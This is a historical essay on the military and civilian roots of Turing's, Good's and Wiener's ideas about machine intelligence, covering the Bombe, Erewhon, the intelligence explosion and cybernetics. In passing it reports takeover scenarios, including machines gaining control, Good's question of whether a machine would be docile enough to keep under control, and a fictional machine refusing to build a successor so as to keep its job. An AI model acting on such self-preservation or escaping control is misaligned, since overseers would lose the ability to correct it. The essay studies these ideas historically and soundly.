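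Michie also recalled Turing's idea that a machine could solve problems by searching through the possible solutions, with rules of thumb to guide it. This is close to what the Bombe did. The codebreakers started from a crib, the German text that they believed part of a message encrypted. The Bombe ran through the possible Enigma settings and stopped at those consistent with the crib, and the staff then tested each one on a replica Enigma.

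To reduce the number of stops, Turing designed an attachment that skipped any position conflicting with a guess about the rings on the Enigma's wheels. Early in 1940, John Herivel, who worked on the army and air force Enigma, found a good way to make such guesses. He assumed that a lazy operator would hardly move the wheels between setting the rings and sending his first message of the day. When he was right, the number of possible ring settings fell from 17,576 to perhaps twenty or thirty. AI researchers now use the term "heuristic" for this kind of rule, which can fail but works often enough to be worth using.

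In the 1948 report Turing proposed that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". Copeland thinks the Bombe probably influenced him, and the resemblance is clear, but Turing explained the idea with examples from other fields. Many problems, he wrote, amount to finding a number with some property. Even writing a computer programme does, since one can number all the possible programmes and look for one that does the job. The right number would usually lie between 2 to the power of 1,000 and 2 to the power of 1,000,000, so there is no hope of trying them in order. He suggested the machine should instead search through proofs in a logical system, his subject before the war, until it reached a theorem that supplied the answer. He also described evolution as a search through combinations of genes, and thought its success gave his proposal some support.

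Turing discussed codebreaking openly elsewhere in the report. He listed five kinds of work for a machine with a brain and hardly any body: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought cryptography might be the most rewarding. He compared the codebreaker to a physicist, with intercepted messages as the observations, the cipher system as the laws of nature, and the day's key as a constant to work out. He added that digital machines could handle cryptography much more easily than physics.

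Turing's secret codebreaking work may also show, less clearly, in his reply to people who thought machines could do only simple, repetitive jobs. He blamed this belief on the limited machinery in use "up to 1940" and cited ENIAC, which dates from 1945, as evidence against it. The impressive new machine Turing knew in 1940 was the Bombe, which he couldn't mention. But he may just have picked a round number.

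All this is good evidence that war work influenced how Turing pictured machine intelligence. It is weaker than the evidence about Good's statistics, because the match is only between a machine and a general idea, and much of the testimony about what Turing said in the war comes from one man interviewed half a century later. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell reached the same view of intelligence as search in the United States about eight years after Turing's report, without knowing about the Bombe. (They are no example of purely civilian thinking, since Newell worked at RAND.)

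It is harder to say whether the war also gave Turing his belief that machines could think. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook traces his discussions of intelligent machinery to both Bletchley Park and his 1936 paper, on the view that the universal machine was already a model of the mind. Gonçalves argues instead that Turing invented the universal machine to prove that no mechanical procedure could settle every mathematical question, not to model human thought. If Gonçalves is right, the earliest sign of the belief dates from the war years.

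The war made the belief more practical. Tommy Flowers, the Post Office engineer who designed Colossus, had shown that electronic machinery could work on a large scale. Flowers later said that once Turing had seen Colossus, he was only waiting for a chance to build his universal machine.

Military machines gave Turing good reasons to believe in machine intelligence, but other people with similar experience came to different conclusions. Newman, whose section had used Colossus, went no further in his own 1951 broadcast than saying that Lovelace's remark needed "to be received with some reserve". Hartree, who had used ENIAC, which the US Army had paid for, insisted that a computer follows its instructions blindly.

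### Butler's warning without a sponsor

In Butler's *Erewhon*, a traveller finds a country that has given up machinery, and he gets into trouble for carrying a watch. Its people had been technically advanced until a professor convinced them that machines would supplant humanity. After a civil war, they destroyed most of their inventions. Butler presents the professor's argument in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", which grew out of his 1863 article. Turing had already listed these chapters in the bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

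The professor first argues that machines could become conscious even though they aren't now, because the earth once had no consciousness and nobody looking at the hot rock would have expected it to appear. The professor also claims, as the article does, that machines evolve faster than living things. Lastly, the professor argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need people to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees.

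In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which Turing cited, a professor argues that machines could gain control without rebelling. People come to depend on machines for food and warmth, and those who don't use the best ones lose out to competitors who do. More and more people therefore spend their lives tending and improving machines. Eventually they cannot stop, because they would die out within six weeks if they suddenly lost all their machines. The professor wants to destroy the machines while that is still possible.

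Turing's talks share some of these ideas. His remark about pigs and rats makes the same comparison between slow animals and fast machines, and like Butler he treated machines as a rival species. But unlike Butler, whose machines don't learn, Turing expected machines to overtake us because they could learn from experience and from each other. He had developed that idea himself, partly in wartime conversation and partly with NPL funding. Butler's professor also argues that people who depend on their machines can't risk turning them off, which is an objection to Turing's suggestion about the power supply.

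Turing probably knew *Erewhon* long before he worked for the military. Gonçalves quotes Turing's mother, Sara, who recalled that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens and thought it had possibly started him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. He was in his late teens around 1930, nearly a decade before Bletchley Park. She published this in 1959, after his death, so it is not strong evidence about his motives, though it is better evidence about when he read the book.

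Turing's citation of Samuel Butler is a serious problem for the military-roots argument. Turing's remark is a warning because it moves from cleverer machines to machines in control, and he cited Butler, a Victorian novelist with no military funding, for that step. Turing's war work supports an earlier step, that machines can be intelligent at all. A critic can fairly say that the war made Butler's story more believable to Turing, since someone who has watched machines do in hours what clerks could never have finished may take it more seriously. But that experience affected how likely he thought the danger was, and seeing what machines can do is a reasonable way to judge that.

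Butler is an imperfect comparison because he may not have believed the warning, so *Erewhon* doesn't show that the argument had convinced anyone. In a preface to the second edition, he denied that he had meant to mock Darwin's theory of evolution, as some reviewers had supposed, and presented the chapters on machines as an example of how plausible a misused analogy can be.

Neither takeover passage mentions the bomb, the Soviet Union or an arms race. Turing made one military comparison in the Third Programme talk, when he said that mathematicians like to know exactly what a computer is going to do and compared this to "planning a military operation". He was describing the ordinary use of computers to follow instructions, which he contrasted with what they might do in future. The lack of other signs of the Cold War proves little, given the secrecy rules.

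### Whether Turing was joking

Some historians doubt that Turing meant these remarks as a warning. Copeland called Turing's predictions about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot described them as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about AI, though she thought the humour had a serious edge. The computer scientist Drew McDermott took the remarks more seriously and wrote that Turing was "his own Mary Shelley", a scientist who supplied the cautionary tale about his own work. In his 1983 biography, Hodges had instead compared Turing to Frankenstein, for what he called the "proud irresponsibility of pure science".

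Gonçalves argues that Turing was being ironic and that his target was intellectuals who protected their own power. The best evidence is Turing's lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who would plan its programmes, and servants, who would feed it with cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time, but thought the masters might refuse to give theirs up and might protect it by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Turing called this human reaction "a very real danger".

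Turing wrote repeatedly about intellectuals' resistance to the idea of intelligent machines. In 1948 he wrote that intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone to admit that humanity could have rivals in intelligence, and had more to lose. In 1950 he described a "Heads in the Sand" objection, the hope that machines could not think because the consequences would be too dreadful, and suggested that intellectuals would find it especially attractive. *A Heretical Theory* also describes intellectuals who are afraid of losing their jobs. Gonçalves concludes that Turing hoped intelligent machines, educated by individual owners rather than by governments or large companies, would help spread power more evenly.

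Gonçalves makes a good case about whom Turing was targeting. Darwin and Hartree had both publicly denied that computers could replace thought, and Turing had reason to be annoyed with them. The evidence for the political hope is much thinner. Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said, as parents do with children, but that isn't a plan for sharing power. The reading also fits the Third Programme talk less well, because there Turing describes the whole species being humbled, professors and card-punchers alike.

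Turing seems to have thought his takeover remark was probably true, and to have enjoyed the discomfort it would cause. Denis Williams, a friend from his Cambridge college, said that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing mixed the two in his 1948 report, where he considered building an artificial man with cameras for eyes and letting it roam the countryside to learn, and noted that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He rejected the plan as too slow and impracticable.

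If Gonçalves is even partly right, Turing was mocking the people who ran British computing, including the director of the laboratory that employed him in 1947. Such mockery was unlikely to please a sponsor, and a general would have learned nothing useful from the prediction that machines would eventually take control.

Jones found only one review of the Third Programme talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly magazine, *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine but wrote that it did not frighten him. He thought Turing was misusing the word "think".

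## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

Civil bodies were paying Turing when he spoke about machines taking control, but Good developed the idea of the intelligence explosion between 1948 and 1964, while he worked for intelligence and defence organisations in Britain and the United States. He is therefore the hardest case to explain for anyone who denies that the military influenced early warnings about AI.

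### Why Good returned to secret work

Good taught mathematics at Manchester University for three years after the war. He told Banks that he left partly because he disliked lecturing, which took time he wanted for research, and partly because Cambridge University Press had turned down his book on probability. He also said the Cold War was "heating up" and he thought he could do more good in government service. So Good already took the Cold War seriously when he joined GCHQ, and the job alone can't explain his outlook.

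He could also be flippant about the work. According to Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, Good said in the early 1950s that as a pure mathematician he might have discovered something bad people could use to do harm, whereas his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless.

In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) gave the dates of his jobs, which can be set beside his work on intelligent machines:

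| Years | Employer | Work on intelligent machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | GCHQ | Review of a computing book (1951); lecture at IBM (December 1958) |
| 1959–62 | Admiralty Research Laboratory | Essay on the social implications of AI (1962) |
| 1962–64 | Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) | Talks (October 1962 and January 1963); first draft of the ultraintelligence paper (April 1963) |
| 1964–67 | Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory | Publication of the paper (1965) |

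He also sat on three British government committees on communications and signals between 1953 and about 1962.

IDA was a non-profit organisation that did research for the US Department of Defense. Its Communications Research Division, in Princeton, employed mathematicians to work on codes and ciphers for the NSA. The connection lasted, and Hogan wrote *General and Special Purpose Computers*, a history of the NSA's computing needs, for a later IDA research centre. Good told Banks that much of his work at IDA was unclassified, but that he thought IDA would still prefer him not to discuss it. He made an exception for his book *The Estimation of Probabilities*.

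IDA's connection with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is easy to miss because Good (1965) gave only his Oxford college and the Atlas laboratory as his addresses. But in a note he wrote that he had finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, and he thanked "Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA" for typing it. IDA was therefore employing Good when he wrote the paper.

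IDA may not have asked for the paper. Good's boss there, Dick Leibler, judged people by what they produced and didn't care what hours they kept. Good recalled that the less technical staff would do almost anything to save the mathematicians' time. Typing his long paper about the brain may have been one of the ways they did so.

The NSA did take an interest. Howard Campaigne, its Chief of Research from 1957 to 1970 according to NSA's *Growing Up with Computers*, wrote an article about the future of computers for the agency's technical journal. NSA's *Declassification Initiatives* dates the article to winter 1965. Ptak (2011) reproduces the article's long bibliography, which includes a paper by Good on the "Economical Construction of an Ultra-Intelligent Machine", dated May 1963 with no publisher listed. This was probably an early version of the 1965 paper, so Campaigne seems to have known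 about Good's work in manuscript.

Campaigne thought that if a thinking machine could be built, it had to be built, as "a matter of self-respect". He compared the task to climbing Everest and putting a man on the moon. Good gave a very different reason, so nothing here suggests that either man took his from the other.

### The explosion in a lecture on the Perceptron

Good had described the intelligence explosion four years before he drafted the paper. He had resigned from GCHQ to take a professorship in Chicago and then changed his mind. The Royal Naval Scientific Service, which paid GCHQ's scientists, still had him on its payroll. Meanwhile, IBM hired him as a consultant for a few weeks to evaluate the Perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt.

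On 17 December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State. IBM printed the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the following June, listing the Royal Naval Scientific Service as his affiliation. Good explained that Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn to tell squares from circles without a programmer defining either. A grid of sensors fed a layer of artificial neurons through random connections, and those neurons fed units that gave the answer. When the machine answered correctly, the experimenter strengthened the neurons that had contributed.

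Good liked the aim of Rosenblatt's project but not its results. He put the choice of a good name, and the publicity it had attracted, first among Rosenblatt's contributions. He also repeated Rosenblatt's statement that his new mathematical work replaced his earlier work and was also incorrect. Good was on the Royal Navy's payroll when he teased the project, which Rosenblatt reported the US Office of Naval Research had been supporting since July 1957.

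On the last page of text, Good wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

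Good also expected little warning, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was close to a "critical size". The world would then pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

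This passage already contains the mechanism, the danger and the need to give the machines the right aim. Good didn't mention the Soviet Union or suggest that anyone should hurry. His advice was of little use to a navy, though part of it may have suited IBM, which sold ordinary computers.

### The argument of 1965

Good set out the argument more carefully in the 1965 paper, where it takes up a single paragraph:

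1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

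The third step is fairly secure. If people designed the first such machine, and it is much better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step needs further argument, because one improvement doesn't guarantee an endless series. Each new machine is better at designing, but the next improvement may also be harder to find.

Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good gave no argument that *k* would be large enough, so his "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if the gains shrank, the machines could still leave people far behind, because the first one would already far surpass them.

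Good's vocabulary may have hidden this gap. "Explosion" and "critical size" both suggest nuclear physics, which has a similar ratio. A chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Turing had made a similar comparison in 1950, when he asked whether a mind could respond to a new idea as an atomic pile above critical size responds to a stray neutron. The bomb made runaway growth easy to picture, and someone picturing it may not ask whether the ratio is above 1.

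This is the best evidence that the atomic age affected Good's mechanism as well as his framing. But chain reactions were widely known by then, so he didn't need a defence job to think of one. A reader who knows nothing about his career can also see the gap.

Good's argument depends on somebody building the first ultraintelligent machine, and he gave separate reasons for thinking that somebody would. He thought a baby's ability to make sense of the world was more remarkable than anything it learned later, so he expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. On British television in August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied, without offering a calculation, that at double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent.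 He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which turned out to be too early.

The proviso in the last step is Good's warning, but it is circular because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, and they could rely on the answer only if the machine was already willing to help them. In the 1959 lecture, Good had put more of the responsibility on the designers, who had to give machines the right aim. He did not explain in either text how to make a machine docile or how to give it an aim.

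Good didn't present the intelligence explosion as his own discovery. He found it curious that people made the point so seldom "outside of science fiction", and he mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. The story makes sense only if readers already understand that machines might design their successors. So a version of the idea was circulating among writers paid by magazine and book buyers.

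### Fifty pages about the brain

Most of the paper is about how a brain recalls things and understands meaning, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write the paper.

Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that excite one another for up to half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. They influence which assembly becomes active next, and two ideas are associated when their assemblies share subassemblies.

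Good illustrated this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If Aitken's brain had one assembly for each digit, the current digit alone couldn't determine the next one, because a 6 is followed by different digits in different places. But no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, so the last six digits are enough to determine the next one, as long as traces of them remain active. After 415926, for example, the next digit is 5.

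To explain learning, Good suggested that a connection between neurons has a small chance of becoming stronger each time it contributes to a success, and a small chance of becoming weaker when it is not in use. An artificial network could follow the same rule, and a teacher could train it by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. To avoid an enormous amount of wiring, Good proposed that the artificial neurons communicate by tiny radio transmitters.

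His war work is easy to recognise in this part of the paper. He treated recall as a search in which each clue adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of a memory's probability, as the clues in Hut 8 had done for cipher settings. He used the term "weight of evidence". He also wrote that a main difficulty was estimating the probability of events that have never occurred, which is the problem Turing had met with the German navy's trigrams. On this point he referred readers to *The Estimation of Probabilities*, the book he connected with IDA. His description of the brain as a communication system, which reconstructs signals from noisy versions of them, would also have suited a man who sat on signals committees. (Engineers at civilian telephone companies thought in the same way.)

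None of this supports Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He defined the ultraintelligent machine only by what it could do, and he allowed that the first one might not use a neural network. A reader could reject everything he wrote about subassemblies and still accept his paragraph about machines designing machines.

Good's computing work contains one closer parallel to the intelligence explosion. At Manchester he had thought of letting users rebuild a computer's elementary instructions to suit a particular problem, which he called "machine building". He told Banks that he probably got the idea by analogy with Colossus. But in machine building a person redesigns the machine, and the machine does not get better at redesigning. No one has found a wartime source for the idea of an intelligence explosion as exact as the one for his statistics.

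### "The survival of man"

The strongest evidence of Cold War influence in the 1965 paper is its first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good didn't say what threatened humanity or why the machine had to come early.

Good came closest to an explanation when he estimated the machine's value. The economist C. F. Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". On these figures, spending £100 million would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were only one in a billion. Critics of longtermism object to calculations like this, in which a vast benefit outweighs a tiny probability.

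Good himself undermined the calculation by writing that the "sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be negative because the human race could become redundant. With the sign uncertain, a larger estimate makes the project more dangerous as well as more attractive.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat suggests that Good wrote the first sentence because he had seen machines help save his country in the 1940s and hoped a better one could save the world in the 1960s. Barrat lists the Soviet Union, the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy among the dangers Good may have had in mind. The assassination can't have prompted the sentence, because it happened seven months after Good finished the first draft. The missile crisis fits much better, because it took place in October 1962,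 the month Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper, in Los Angeles.

Fear of nuclear war is the most likely explanation for the word "early". Many people feared such a war in 1963, and someone who fears a catastrophe within a few years has a reason to want help quickly. But the other problems Good mentioned were civilian. He wrote that the machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men". In his 1962 essay, which Barrat quotes, he expected them to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, to cause unemployment by designing robots, and then to suggest political and economic remedies.

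The sentence also doesn't call for winning an arms race. Good wrote about the survival of "man", without mentioning the West, and he didn't say which country should build the machine or that the work should be secret. He published the argument in *Advances in Computers*, where Soviet engineers could read it too. Still, "build it early" suited an agency that wanted more powerful computers much better than Good's earlier hope for a longer transition did.

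Good's change of advice is the best guide to what the Cold War affected. Both texts describe the same mechanism, but in 1958 he wanted people to have time to adapt, and by 1963 he wanted the machine soon. In between, he had moved from a British defence employer to an American one, and the superpowers had come close to war over Cuba. Either could explain his new urgency, but the Cuban crisis seems the better explanation, because he had worked in defence throughout and had not shown this urgency before.

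### Good's change of mind

Good later took back the first sentence. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave a copy to Barrat, who published an extract.

Good later quoted his sentence about survival and noted that he had written it during the Cold War. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that, because of "international competition", people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

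Barrat gets some details wrong, such as putting Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley instead of Hut 8 and dating the evaluation of the Perceptron to 1960. But there is little reason to doubt the extract. It is a direct quotation from a document, its source was close to Good, and Good's curriculum vitae confirms the award and the year.

It is less clear what Good's later remark proves about the original sentence. "During the Cold War" gives a date, but Good didn't say that fear of the Soviet Union had made him write the sentence, and he was looking back after 35 years. The most natural reading is still that he thought the sentence belonged to its time, which supports the view that the Cold War gave the paper its urgency.

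Good still accepted the mechanism, since he could hardly have feared that machines would take over unless he believed they could become far more capable than people. His new pessimism came from a different claim, that rival countries would not hold back even if they saw the danger. This is arms-race reasoning, and it appears in Good's thinking more than thirty years after he left IDA, when he had no defence employer to please. He may well have learned it from the Cold War, but one can still check the claim by looking at how governments behave when they compete over a dangerous technology.

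Records of Good's secret work could still change this account. He refused to tell Banks anything about what he did at GCHQ, and most of what he wrote there and at IDA is closed to historians. They don't know, and his published papers don't show, whether either employer asked him to study machine intelligence, whether he described the intelligence explosion in a classified report before he published it, or how the 1963 manuscript reached Campaigne.

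The files from Good's first years at GCHQ would be the most useful. In 1965 he referred readers to three of his earlier works on the intelligence explosion, the first of which was his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree. When he wrote that review, he had been at GCHQ for about three years but had been talking with Turing about intelligent machines for ten.

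## Norbert Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

Unlike Good's employers, Wiener's wartime sponsor left contracts, diaries and minutes that historians can read. These records show that a military problem led Wiener to think about machines with goals. He offered to help with the war in 1940, and by January 1943 he and two colleagues had published a definition of purpose that covered a cat, a torpedo and a person lifting a glass of water.

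### Aiming where the plane will be

In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who had founded the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) that year to organise American war research. One of its sections, under the mathematician Warren Weaver, handled fire control, the engineering of aiming guns and timing their fire.

*Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell 1996) reconstructs the project from the NDRC section's records. The NDRC gave Wiener a contract on 1 December 1940 for a "General Mathematical Theory of Prediction and Applications", and he hired Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer. A second contract paid $2,000 for a written report. The two contracts together cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of what the NDRC spent on fire control.

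An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to arrive, and in that time a plane flying at 100 metres a second covers 2 kilometres. A gunner could assume that the plane would fly straight on, but even then he needed a very accurate estimate of its speed. An error of 1 metre a second puts the shell 20 metres out, and a shell was useless unless it burst within about ten metres of the target. A pilot under fire was also likely to swerve.

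Wiener and Bigelow first designed an electrical network that tracked a plane's path and extrapolated it. The network worked on smooth curves, but a sharp turn made it oscillate violently. Wiener concluded that no adjustment would fix this, because a device sensitive enough to follow the plane closely would also overreact to sudden changes.

They turned to statistics instead. Suppose a pilot weaves from side to side across a straight course, and his distance from it has a correlation of 0.8 with his distance one second later. If he is now 100 metres to the left, the best simple guess is that he will be 80 metres to the left in a second. If the correlation keeps shrinking at the same rate, the guess is 64 metres after two seconds and about 1 metre after twenty, when his current distance from the course is almost no help in predicting where he will be.

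Wiener's predictor measured patterns of this kind in the plane's recent track, predicted its next position, compared the prediction with what the plane did, and corrected itself. It started afresh with every plane. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of physics Peter Galison explained that data from one pilot were not much use for predicting another. The predictor had only seconds to learn each pilot's habits.

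### Two seconds instead of twenty

Weaver and his colleagues saw a laboratory demonstration of the predictor on 1 July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who operated the device, said it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But the device could predict at most two seconds ahead, and Weaver wrote in his diary that he didn't know whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

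Mindell gives several reasons for the failure. Wiener's mathematics assumed a very long record of the plane's past flight, but a gun crew had only a few seconds of tracking data. Starting and stopping the calculation added errors, and the electronics were complicated.

Wiener also designed the predictor to minimise the wrong quantity, the average squared error, which gives heavy weight to large misses. Suppose one device misses by 5 metres half the time and by 200 metres the other half, while a second always misses by 30 metres. The second is far better by Wiener's measure, even though it never hits the target.

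Wiener listed three obstacles to accurate prediction: bad tracking, only ten seconds of usable flight path, and the enemy's chance to change course while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that the last mattered most. On recorded flights, his method did only slightly better than a much simpler one by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener objected that the comparison used only two flights, but the NDRC ended the project in January 1943. According to Galison's 1994 article "The Ontology of the Enemy", Wiener wished he had produced something "to kill a few of the enemy" instead of showing how not to try to kill them.

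Wiener's sponsor had given him a problem but little direction. That summer he and Bigelow had set off on a tour of military sites without an itinerary or authorisation. Weaver's office was receiving telegrams asking where "these two infants" were, and Weaver marked his note for filing under "innocents abroad".

### A definition of purpose

In the month the project ended, Wiener and Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. The paper proposed studying any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside. An anti-aircraft gunner has to treat a pilot this way, since he can see the plane move but can't ask the pilot what he intends.

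"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Wiener and his co-authors admitted that this definition was vague and added a more exact idea, negative feedback. A system has negative feedback when signals from the goal show how far off it is and the system uses them to reduce the error. A torpedo that seeks its target does this. A clock doesn't, because it moves towards no final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A frog's strike at a fly has a goal but works without negative feedback, because it is too fast to be corrected on the way.

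"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology," the 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, ranks predictions by difficulty. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, which requires predicting one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a higher-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict both the target's path and the stone's. The paper suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in their ability to make higher-order predictions.

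Feedback can fail by overcorrecting. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, turn back too far, and swing more and more widely until it misses altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, make similar swings when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, and they spill it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in such movements.

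The paper doesn't mention the predictor, but the war work is easy to recognise in it. Wiener and Bigelow had met the growing oscillation in their first design, and they had prepared an experiment in which a person tracked a spot of light along a wall. Like Good's article on animal species, the paper looked civilian but was written by people who had been working on a military problem. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, also traces the paper to the predictor, and credits Rosenblueth's influence for the move to treat machines, animals and people alike.

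In 1950 Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, objected that almost anything could meet the definition. His examples included a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by. Each could count as purposeful because it reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A gambler could give a roulette wheel a purpose by fixing a lead weight to its rim. Taylor thought the three men had merely given an old word a new meaning, which he called "entirely correct, but scarcely significant".

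In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) accepted the crooked wheel as purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile, which steers itself. They considered it irrelevant to science whether machines are really like people.

Feedback distinguishes the torpedo from the falling brick better than the original definition does. The brick stays on course if the passer-by steps aside, but the torpedo turns when the ship turns. Taylor had a harder example, a missile that slides along a taut wire fixed to its target. If the target moves, the wire moves and the missile follows, though nobody would say that the missile is seeking anything. So the definition doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by wanting something. A ship's captain doesn't need that meaning, though, because he only needs to know whether the torpedo will follow his ship.

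### Galison's thesis about the enemy

Galison argued in 1994 that cybernetics grew out of one of three pictures of the enemy from the Second World War. Allied propaganda often showed the Japanese as subhuman. To bomber crews, the enemy was people far below whom they never saw. Wiener pictured the enemy as a skilled, rational opponent, so closely joined to his machine that it made no difference to the gunner whether a swerve came from the pilot, the plane or the wind. Galison traced cybernetics to this third picture.

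In Galison's account, Wiener then extended this picture of the enemy pilot to people in general. The gunner on Wiener's own side also had delays and errors, so Wiener analysed him as the same kind of mechanism as the pilot, and then moved on to the nervous system. On the day of the 1942 demonstration, Wiener remarked that his equipment was among the closest mechanical approaches yet made to physiological behaviour. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring offered him an initial list of fourteen mental functions to imitate with circuits. By 1950, Galison writes, Wiener saw no scientific difference between human intention and the self-regulation of machines.

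Wiener had a theory about gremlins, the imps that airmen blamed for trouble in flight. Engineers design wings to steady a plane, and a pilot who forces it into an unusual manoeuvre feels the wings resist. Wiener thought this built-in correction could easily feel like a hostile personality.

### The two devils

Wiener later distinguished two kinds of opponent, named after religious ideas of evil. The NEXT's *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes his 1950 description of the scientist as playing a game against "the arch-enemy, disorganization". He asked whether this devil was Manichaean or Augustinian. The Manichaean devil wants to win and will bluff, cheat and change his methods, while the Augustinian devil is only the absence of order. Nature is the second kind of opponent, because its laws may be hard for a physicist to discover but don't change as he gets close to finding them.

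Wiener's predictor modeled the pilot as part of nature, although a pilot can be a Manichaean opponent, one who changes his tactics to avoid defeat. If he notices that the shells keep bursting to his left, he can turn right. Wiener's NDRC report, *The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, dealt with series whose statistical properties stay the same over time. Its methods applied equally to economic data, which involve no pilot evading fire.

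The theory Wiener wrote for the NDRC does not include an enemy who schemes, which is a difficulty for Galison's thesis. Such an enemy is much more like a player in von Neumann's theory of games, whom Wiener described as "perfectly intelligent" and "perfectly ruthless". Still, the war certainly made Wiener think about pilots, and it may have encouraged him to see people as machines.

### What was older than the war

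Historians of engineering raise a different objection, that Galison gives Wiener too much credit. In 1927, Harold Black of Bell Laboratories built an amplifier with negative feedback to prevent distortion in long-distance telephone calls. At MIT, Harold Hazen developed self-correcting motors for calculating machines that grew out of research on electric power networks. Both men published on feedback in 1934. Scherffig (2009), in *The Human Being as a Servo*, concludes that engineers had already done much to unite control with communication, and machines with their human operators, without Wiener's help. Mindell (2002), in *Between Human and Machine*, likewise finds that these ideas were spreading through engineering before Wiener stated them.

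Physiology was another source. Walter Cannon had described in 1932 how the body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady, and Rosenblueth was his chief collaborator. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch, a regular in these discussions, began his account of what led to the 1943 paper with Cannon's work, not anti-aircraft guns.

The older history was partly military too, though. The US Navy had long used feedback to aim ships' guns, and it sent officers to study under Hazen. The idea of the human operator as a feedback device also came from fire control. In May 1941, a year before Wiener is known to have mentioned it, Hazen told Weaver that they should study "the human being as a servo", meaning a self-correcting motor. He noted that this made the operator "nothing more or less than a robot", which he thought an operator should be. On Mindell's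 evidence, then, the idea came from other people working for the same sponsor as Wiener.

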